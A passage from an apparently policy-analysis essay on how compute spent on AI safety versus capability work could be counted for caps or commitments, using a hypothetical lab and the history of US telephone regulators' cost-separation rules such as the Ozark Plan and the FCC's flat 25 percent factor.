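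Monitoring can be a much larger item; OpenAI's figure is 20 percent. It is better to leave monitoring out of the capability total and use the log's links to monitored jobs to check that the monitors do nothing else. The monitors do not make the model more capable, but OpenAI requires them for some of its reinforcement learning, so a strict reader could count them as support for training a more capable model. Counting them would penalize developers for careful monitoring, because every extra hour of it would use up part of their cap.

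Dangerous-capability tests are harder to classify, because the product team can use some of the results to decide what to train next. Counting a test as non-capability work is easier to defend if its results go only to the staff who make safety decisions. If the product team uses the results too, the one-sided rule favours counting the hours as capability work.

### The example lab under opposite rules

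Under the one-sided rule, the example lab's whole post-training run and its 6 million hours of general benchmarks count as capability work. The 5 million hours of safety-only work count as safety, as do the 4 million hours of dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming if those have no significant capability benefit.

The opposite rule counts a job as safety work if it has any safety purpose. This includes the whole post-training run, the dangerous-capability tests and the red-teaming. It arguably includes the general benchmarks too, if their results inform decisions about risk.

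| Rule | Safety | Capability | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any capability benefit makes a job capability work | 5–9% | 76–80% | 15% |
| Any safety purpose makes a job safety work | 39–45% | 40–46% | 15% |

Both rules are simple, and neither requires the lab to estimate the length of a run that never happened. But the opposite rule, which counts every dual-purpose run as safety work, is far easier to exploit. If the lab added a few safety examples to each of its capability-only jobs, it could claim a safety purpose for another 40 million hours and report a safety share of 85 percent. Under the one-sided rule, those examples would not change the reported share. To inflate it, the lab would have to hide a job's capability benefit, which is harder than finding a safety purpose for the job, although a determined company might sometimes succeed.

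The drawback of the one-sided rule is that it understates safety work. It counts none of the example run as safety work, not even the 3 million hours that safety training added. The understatement would be large at any developer that teaches safety and skills together. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. The rule would count all the compute for such a stage as capability work. Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent for safety research also left out mixed work.

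### The incentive to separate safety from capability

Counting every dual-purpose run as capability work may also lead a lab to cut safety training. Suppose the rule counts 76 million hours of capability compute for the example lab, and a cap allows 73 million. The lab could comply by removing the safety training from its post-training run, which would shorten the run from 30 million hours to 27 million. The model would be less safe, and the lab would still do the same amount of capability work.

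The lab could instead train for capability and safety in two separate jobs, if that produced an equally good model. The jobs would take 27 million and 12 million hours, 9 million more than the combined run, and the lab has enough idle chips for both. If the safety job had no capability benefit, the capability total would again fall to 73 million hours, and reported safety work would rise from 9 million to 21 million. The lab would meet the cap and more than double its safety share by wasting 9 million hours of compute. An auditor could treat the two jobs as one because they train the same model, but would then need a rule for deciding which jobs belong together.

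The one-sided rule could distort choices between research methods in the same way. Yuan and colleagues found that a combined reward for helpfulness and safety worked better than refusal training. Under the rule, compute for the combined method counts against the cap, while compute for refusal training alone might not. A lab close to its cap would have a reason to choose the less effective method.

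One remedy is to count against the cap only the compute that a capability-only run would have used, which is 27 million hours with or without safety training. The lab would then gain nothing by leaving the safety training out. But nobody would have performed the capability-only run, so the regulator would have to rely on an estimate, which the lab would want to be low. A simpler partial remedy is to keep the cap one-sided and require the lab to publish its mixed work as a separate line. Readers could then see how much safety work the 5 to 9 percent might omit, although the lab would still have a reason to drop safety training when close to the cap.

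When the count is used to pace AI development, it is meant to discourage mixed work somewhat, because an hour of compute that improves both safety and capability still brings more capable models closer. A company can still use its capped hours for such work if the safety benefit is worth it. Understating safety work is a more serious fault when readers use the same figure to judge how much a company cares about safety.

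If the limit were on models' measured abilities, no one would need to classify compute as safety or capability work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. But Jared Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The example run could make the lab's model much better at coding without changing its pretraining loss.

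### Committing to a fixed safety share

Regulators could require a minimum safety share instead of a maximum capability share. Gan studied the cost of fixing that share before anyone knows how well safety research works. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing top experts. Capability research starts with 50 percent of compute, safety research with 5 percent and customers with 45 percent. The cost of a rule is the value of the services that customers lose, and the main comparisons cap it at 11.5 percent of the value they would have received in the period. If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers, that cap allows a constant safety share of 14.77 percent.

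Gan found that, across the cases tested, fixing a constant share early costs little as long as safety work doesn't also advance capability. When it does, the cost of each rule changes, so a regulator that doesn't know how large the effect is won't know which shares its budget allows.

Gan's equation for the speed of research helps to explain this:

Speed = φ(F) × √(x × K)

Suppose an hour of safety research advances capabilities half as much as an hour of capability research. If capability research starts with 50 percent of compute and safety research with 5 percent, the effective share for capability research is 50 + 2.5 = 52.5 percent. Raising the safety share to 14.77 percent lifts the effective share to about 57.4 percent, although capability research has gained no compute. Research speed grows with the square root of the effective share, so with the same total compute and level of capability,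 research is √(57.4 ÷ 52.5), or about 1.045, times as fast, and the period ends roughly half a month sooner. Customers get better models earlier, which reduces their losses, but safety knowledge has less time to build up before each new capability arrives.

Counting every dual-purpose run as capability work would make Gan's favourable case more realistic, because it would limit the safety share to work with little capability benefit. It could also make the required share less useful. Gan assumes safety learning rises by about 36 percent when the share goes from 5 to 14.77 percent. If the most productive safety work also improves capability, a lab that could not count that work might learn less about safety from the same compute.

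*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a more specific target. Developers would commit 25 percent of compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of general capability, and the share would rise with further gains. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25 percent is the midpoint of 20 to 30 percent, ptd's low estimate of the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety.

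For the timing, ptd compares the worst nuclear disaster, which caused about $700 billion in damage, with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. The 36 points from 169 to 205 would multiply it by 2^(36/5), or about 147, raising the damage from an attack like the Binance hack to between $440 billion and $880 billion. ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and considers 25 percent far too little for such capable models, but wants a commitment that companies might accept and that would set a precedent for stronger ones.

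In the nuclear comparison, estimating the safety share of a plant's cost also requires an allocation rule, because some equipment, such as control rods, both regulates a reactor's power and shuts it down in an emergency. A 25 percent commitment for AI would need a similar rule for mixed runs. Measured against R&D compute, the example lab already exceeds 25 percent if every run with any safety purpose counts as safety work. Under the one-sided rule, it would need another 16 to 20 million GPU-hours of safety work to reach 25 percent, and giving all 15 million of its idle GPU-hours to safety researchers would bring it to 24 percent at most.

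## How telecommunications regulators divided joint costs

Since the 1940s, American telephone regulators have used official rules to divide the cost of a household's telephone line between local and long-distance calls, which is about as hard as dividing the cost of a mixed training run. The line carries both kinds of call, and it costs the same to build and maintain no matter how many of either the household makes.

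Once the line exists, each kind of call adds almost nothing to its cost, but either kind alone would need the whole line. The incremental cost of each service is therefore close to zero and its stand-alone cost is the full cost of the line, so any division satisfies both limits. Regulators still needed to agree on one division because state commissions set rates for calls within a state, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set them for calls between states, and both based rates on cost. Without an agreement, a company might recover the same cost from both sets of customers.

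### Smith v. Illinois Bell

The duty to divide joint costs goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1930). In 1923 the Illinois Commerce Commission cut the rates for coin-box telephones in Chicago. Illinois Bell sued, arguing that the new rates would deprive it of a fair return on its property, and a lower court agreed. By then, the Supreme Court noted, the company had set aside more than $11 million to refund to subscribers if it lost.

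The lower court had tested the rates against all the company's Chicago property, including the part that served interstate calls. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because a state commission has authority only over business within its state. Judges therefore needed separate figures for the property, revenue and expenses of that business. The Court required only "reasonable measures" for the separation and did not prescribe a formula.

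### From measured use to a flat 25 percent

The first national manual for dividing these costs appeared in 1947. It divided the cost of the local line by measured use, the interstate share of all the minutes subscribers spent on calls. Minutes are easy to verify, but the cost of a line does not depend on them. Minutes also depend on prices. Most households paid a flat monthly fee for local calls but by the minute for long-distance ones, so they made fewer long-distance calls than they would have at a flat fee.

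Regulators began adding to the measured share to compensate for this. In October 1970 the FCC-NARUC Joint Board (1970), a panel of federal and state commissioners, recommended a new formula called the Ozark Plan, after their meetings at Lake Ozark, Missouri. The FCC adopted it the same day:

Interstate share of line cost = 0.85 × U + 2 × U × R

U is the interstate share of minutes in a company's area. R is the average price of a three-minute interstate call from that area, divided by the average price of a three-minute long-distance call nationwide. The first term was meant to charge interstate and local minutes at the same rate, and the second was meant to make up for calls that prices had discouraged. If R is about 1.2, the formula assigns interstate service roughly 3.3 times its share of use.

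California's commission objected that the formula divided costs partly according to prices. If interstate calls became more expensive relative to other long-distance calls, the formula would assign more of the cost to interstate service, which could push its prices up again. The Joint Board replied that anyone who accepted an adjustment for calls that high prices discouraged had to take prices into account.

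The formula's effects became clearer as long-distance calling grew. *MCI Telecommunications Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Bazelon, 1984), a federal appeals court opinion, cites an FCC estimate that the interstate share of use would rise from 5.5 percent in 1972 to 8.3 percent in 1983. The table applies the successive rules to these shares, using a hypothetical line that costs $20 a month.

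| Rule | Interstate share of use | Interstate share of line cost | Interstate part of a $20 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured use | 8.3% | 8.3% | $1.66 |
| Ozark Plan, 1972 | 5.5% | About 18% | $3.60 |
| Ozark Plan, 1983, if the FCC had not intervened | 8.3% | About 27% | $5.50 |
| Flat factor | Any | 25% | $5.00 |

The line costs assigned to interstate service rose from about $1.9 billion to $11.2 billion over the same period. Bazelon attributed this to the formula, under which the assigned share grew about three times as fast as use, measured in percentage points. But the formula alone cannot explain a sixfold rise in cost, because use rose only 50 percent and multiplying it by 3.3 does not change that percentage. If the multiplier stayed near 3.3, total line costs must have roughly quadrupled, from about $10 billion to $41 billion. Dividing the later total by measured use would have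 assigned about $3.4 billion to interstate service, so the weighting moved nearly $8 billion a year in costs from local and other in-state customers to interstate callers.

Local subscribers gained to the extent that their rates stayed lower, and state commissioners gained by avoiding unpopular rate increases. People who made many interstate calls paid for this. The high price of those calls also gave large customers a reason to bypass the local network by building or renting their own connections to long-distance carriers.

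The FCC decided that the adjustment for discouraged calls had become excessive, and in 1982 it froze the interstate share at the previous year's levels, about 26 percent on average. MCI, a long-distance company that competed with AT&T, argued in court that *Smith* required costs to be divided by measured use. Louisiana's commission also sued, because it wanted the interstate share to keep rising. Bazelon rejected both challenges and upheld the freeze, reasoning that dividing costs involves policy choices that the Constitution does not settle.

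The FCC then adopted a flat interstate share of 25 percent, which it phased in over eight years. It had not derived this figure from any measurement. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Rural Telephone Coalition v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988), the FCC defended the figure mainly by arguing that it was close to the existing average and so would not disrupt local rates. MCI called the charge a tax and a forbidden subsidy. The court rejected both arguments and accepted 25 percent as a reasonable step in a transition.

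The FCC moved towards charging each subscriber a flat amount for having a line. It had concluded that collecting a fixed cost through charges for use discriminated among callers (FCC, 1983). With a flat charge, regulators no longer had to divide the line's cost among calls, but they still had to divide it between the FCC's charges and the states'. The FCC set the flat charges low at first because it feared that a sudden increase would lead some people to give up their telephones.

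### Frozen since 2001

The flat factor applied only to the line and similar equipment. Companies still measured use for most other shared equipment, but the measurements became less meaningful as the network changed. The FCC's *Jurisdictional Separations Reform and Referral to the Federal-State Joint Board* (1997) gives the example of switches, the machines that connect calls. An older switch reserved a circuit for the whole of a call, so minutes were a sensible measure of the call's use of the switch. Newer switches send data in packets without reserving a circuit, so the number of packets might be a better measure.

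The FCC froze the old percentages in 2001 instead of choosing new measures. Companies under the freeze keep using their earlier allocation factors and do not have to calculate new ones. The FCC's *Jurisdictional Separations and Referral to the Federal-State Joint Board* (2006) extended the freeze on what it called an interim basis. A later order extended it until reform or the end of 2024, whichever came first.

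In November 2024 the FCC extended the freeze again, by up to six years, for local telephone companies whose rates are still regulated to yield a permitted return on their costs. The freeze covers 2026 and can last until the end of 2030. In March 2025 the FCC (2025) invited comments on the future of the separations rules. Communications Daily's *Carrier Groups FCC Shouldnt Delete Separations Rules but Make Freeze Permanent* (2025) reports that carriers asked the FCC to keep both the rules and the freeze, although rural customers are moving to broadband-only lines.

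### Regulated and competitive business

From the 1960s, telephone companies also wanted to sell computer services that the FCC did not regulate. A company that charged part of the cost of those services to its telephone customers could undercut competitors. At first the FCC tried to prevent this mainly by requiring separate subsidiaries. It later decided that separation wasted shared resources and delayed new services, so it adopted accounting rules in the 1987 Joint Cost Order.

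The order led to section 64.901 of the federal telecommunications rules. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a company first assigns costs directly to regulated or nonregulated activities wherever possible. It groups the remaining costs, which the rule calls common costs, into categories of similar items. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives three methods for dividing each category, in order of preference:

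1. Analyse the origin of the cost directly.
2. If that is impossible, find an indirect causal link to another category that the company has already assigned or divided.
3. If there is no such link, use a general allocator, which is the ratio of all the expenses that the company has already assigned or attributed to each side.

For example, a company might divide the cost of a repair crew according to the crew's time sheets, and the cost of the crew's supervisor in the same proportion. If nothing links the cost of the chief executive's office to either activity, the company would divide that cost using the general allocator.

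The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1997) changed the rules for general-purpose computers because some companies also used them for nonregulated billing services. The FCC required lower limits on regulated prices so that telephone charges would not recover the cost of that billing work.

Large companies had to file manuals describing their methods, and independent accountants had to report each year on whether the companies had followed them. GAO's *Telephone Communications* (1987), a report by the auditing agency of the US Congress, called these measures essential but insufficient. The accountants could check that a company had kept records and applied its manual consistently, but the FCC still had to judge whether the result was acceptable. The FCC had 15 auditors for an industry with more than $84 billion in annual revenue, and it had proposed cutting three of them.

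### The example lab under the FCC's steps

The same steps can divide the example lab's compute if safety and capability replace regulated and nonregulated business. If the lab assigns its dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming to safety and its general benchmarks to capability, direct assignment covers 55 million GPU-hours. The 30-million-hour post-training run and 15 million idle hours remain unassigned.

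The lab can next use its estimates for separate runs to work out where the run's cost comes from. This assigns 3 million hours to safety and 18 million to capability, and leaves the 9 million joint hours unassigned.

| Step | Safety | Capability | Hours left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assignment | 9m | 46m | 45m |
| Direct analysis of the run | 3m | 18m | 24m |
| Indirect causal link | 0 | 0 | 24m |
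| General allocator | 3.8m | 20.2m | 0 |
| Total | 15.8m | 84.2m | |

The allocator assigns safety 12/76, or 15.8 percent, of the last 24 million hours. Safety's share of the whole run is about 4.4 million hours, within the limits of 3 million and 12 million.

The general allocator divides the joint hours without evidence of what caused them. If the lab has no estimates for separate runs, it has to divide the whole run this way. The ratio is then 9 ÷ 55, which assigns safety 4.9 million hours of the run. If the safety team does another 5 million hours of small experiments on idle chips, the ratio rises to 14 ÷ 60 and safety's share of the run rises to 7 million hours, even though the run hasn't changed.

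The idle hours are easier to deal with, because telephone companies had a similar problem. In 1996 about 68 percent of the large companies' fibre and 30 percent of their copper lines to customers were spare. The separations rules divided the cost of spare equipment in the same proportions as the cost of equipment in use. In its 1997 notice, the FCC objected that ordinary telephone customers could pay for fibre that companies had installed for future high-capacity services. It suggested dividing the cost by expected use, as its rules for dividing costs between regulated and nonregulated business already required for lines and switching equipment.

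If the example lab bought its idle chips for a capability run planned for the next quarter, dividing by expected use would assign all 15 million idle hours to capability and reduce safety's total from 15.8 million to 13.4 million hours. An auditor could check the lab's stated reason for buying the chips against purchase orders and plans written before anyone calculated the safety share. No such document would divide the 9 million joint hours, so the FCC's steps can divide them only by convention, as Thomas would have predicted.

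### Forward-looking prices after 1996

Competition made hidden subsidies between customers harder to maintain. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained why in a case about rural service. If a company charges city customers more than cost to charge rural customers less, a competitor can win the city customers by offering them a price equal to cost. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress told the FCC to replace these subsidies with specific and predictable support.

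The Act also required established local companies to lease parts of their networks, such as lines and switches, to competitors. The FCC based the price of each part, or element, on its total element long-run incremental cost (TELRIC). Regulators estimated what it would cost to provide the whole quantity of an element in an efficient network that used the best technology then available but kept the company's switching offices where they were. They then added a reasonable share of common costs, such as management.

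This change of cost object removed much of the old problem. The cost of a line is joint between local and long-distance calls, but it is a direct cost of the line. A competitor that leased the line could use it for both kinds of call, so nobody had to divide the price between them.

The established companies objected that prices based on a hypothetical network would not recover what they had spent on their real ones, which had often cost more. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's method. It held that the word "cost" in the Act did not require regulators to use the companies' past spending.

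For the example lab, TELRIC would give a price for the whole run. If an efficient lab with current chips could do the same training for $45 million, the price charged to an outsider who wanted the trained model would start from that figure, even though the lab spent $60 million. But pricing the whole run this way doesn't help to divide its cost between safety and capability work.

### What telephone regulators had

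Telephone regulators had the legal authority to make all the companies use the same system of accounts, with hundreds of cost categories. AI developers have no common accounting system for compute, and Anthropic chose its own definition of safety research for its 6 percent figure.

Telephone companies also sold separate services that they could meter. They could assign each minute of an interstate call to interstate service, even though the call did not cause the cost of the line. A lab cannot meter safety and capability work separately within a mixed training run, since even a token of safety data can serve both purposes.

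The greatest difference from AI is probably that telephone prices depended on how the costs were divided. If the interstate share was too high, long-distance companies lost money, and if it was too low, state commissions faced higher local rates. Each side had a reason to study and challenge the formula, as MCI and Louisiana did in the same case. Nobody's bill rises when an AI developer overstates its safety share. A binding cap on capability compute would raise the stakes for developers, but they would all want to classify less work as capability. Unless competitors could challenge one another's figures, regulators would have to do most of the challenging themselves.

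### Auditable or political?

The rules arguably made the figures auditable. Once the FCC had published the Ozark formula, anyone with the minutes and prices could calculate the interstate share, and a company could not quietly choose a more favourable method. Regulators could also settle some disputes with evidence. California claimed that nearly half the cost of local switching equipment did not vary with use. A study of about 200 switching offices found that the share was 25 percent, and the Joint Board adopted that figure because California offered no proof of its own.

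The other reading is that the rules made the figures political. Nicholas Johnson, an FCC commissioner who dissented from the Ozark Plan, called the allocations "inherently arbitrary" and the plan a political accommodation among state commissions, the industry and the FCC. The plan moved roughly $130 million to interstate service when the states faced rising local costs and AT&T had agreed to cut its interstate rates. According to California, AT&T had presented the finished plan to the commissions' staff, who had 26 working days to consider it and made no changes.

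The political reading better explains why regulators chose a particular formula. No measurement of the line could have produced a multiplier of 3.3 or a share of 25 percent, and GAO quotes the FCC's admission that its manual contained "intentional policy choices". The auditing reading explains what happened after each choice, when companies had to apply the same published rule and outsiders could check the results. A frozen percentage is the easiest to audit because nobody has to measure anything, but after 25 years it may have little to do with how people use the network.

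Johnson thought there could be a good case for subsidizing telephone service so that more people could afford it, but he wanted the FCC to say openly that it was doing so and to show who would benefit. A regulator of AI developers could follow that advice by stating that its percentage for mixed runs is a policy choice and publishing its reasons.

A flat 25 percent factor would assign safety 7.5 million hours of the example run, which happens to equal safety's Shapley value. But the lab could exploit this factor the same way it could exploit a rule that counts every dual-purpose run as safety work. By adding a few safety examples to each capability-only job, it could claim another 10 million safety hours. The FCC's flat factor was harder to exploit this way because most telephone lines could already carry both kinds of call. A flat factor for AI would therefore need a minimum amount of safety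 work before a run counted as mixed, and developers would have a reason to lobby over that minimum too.
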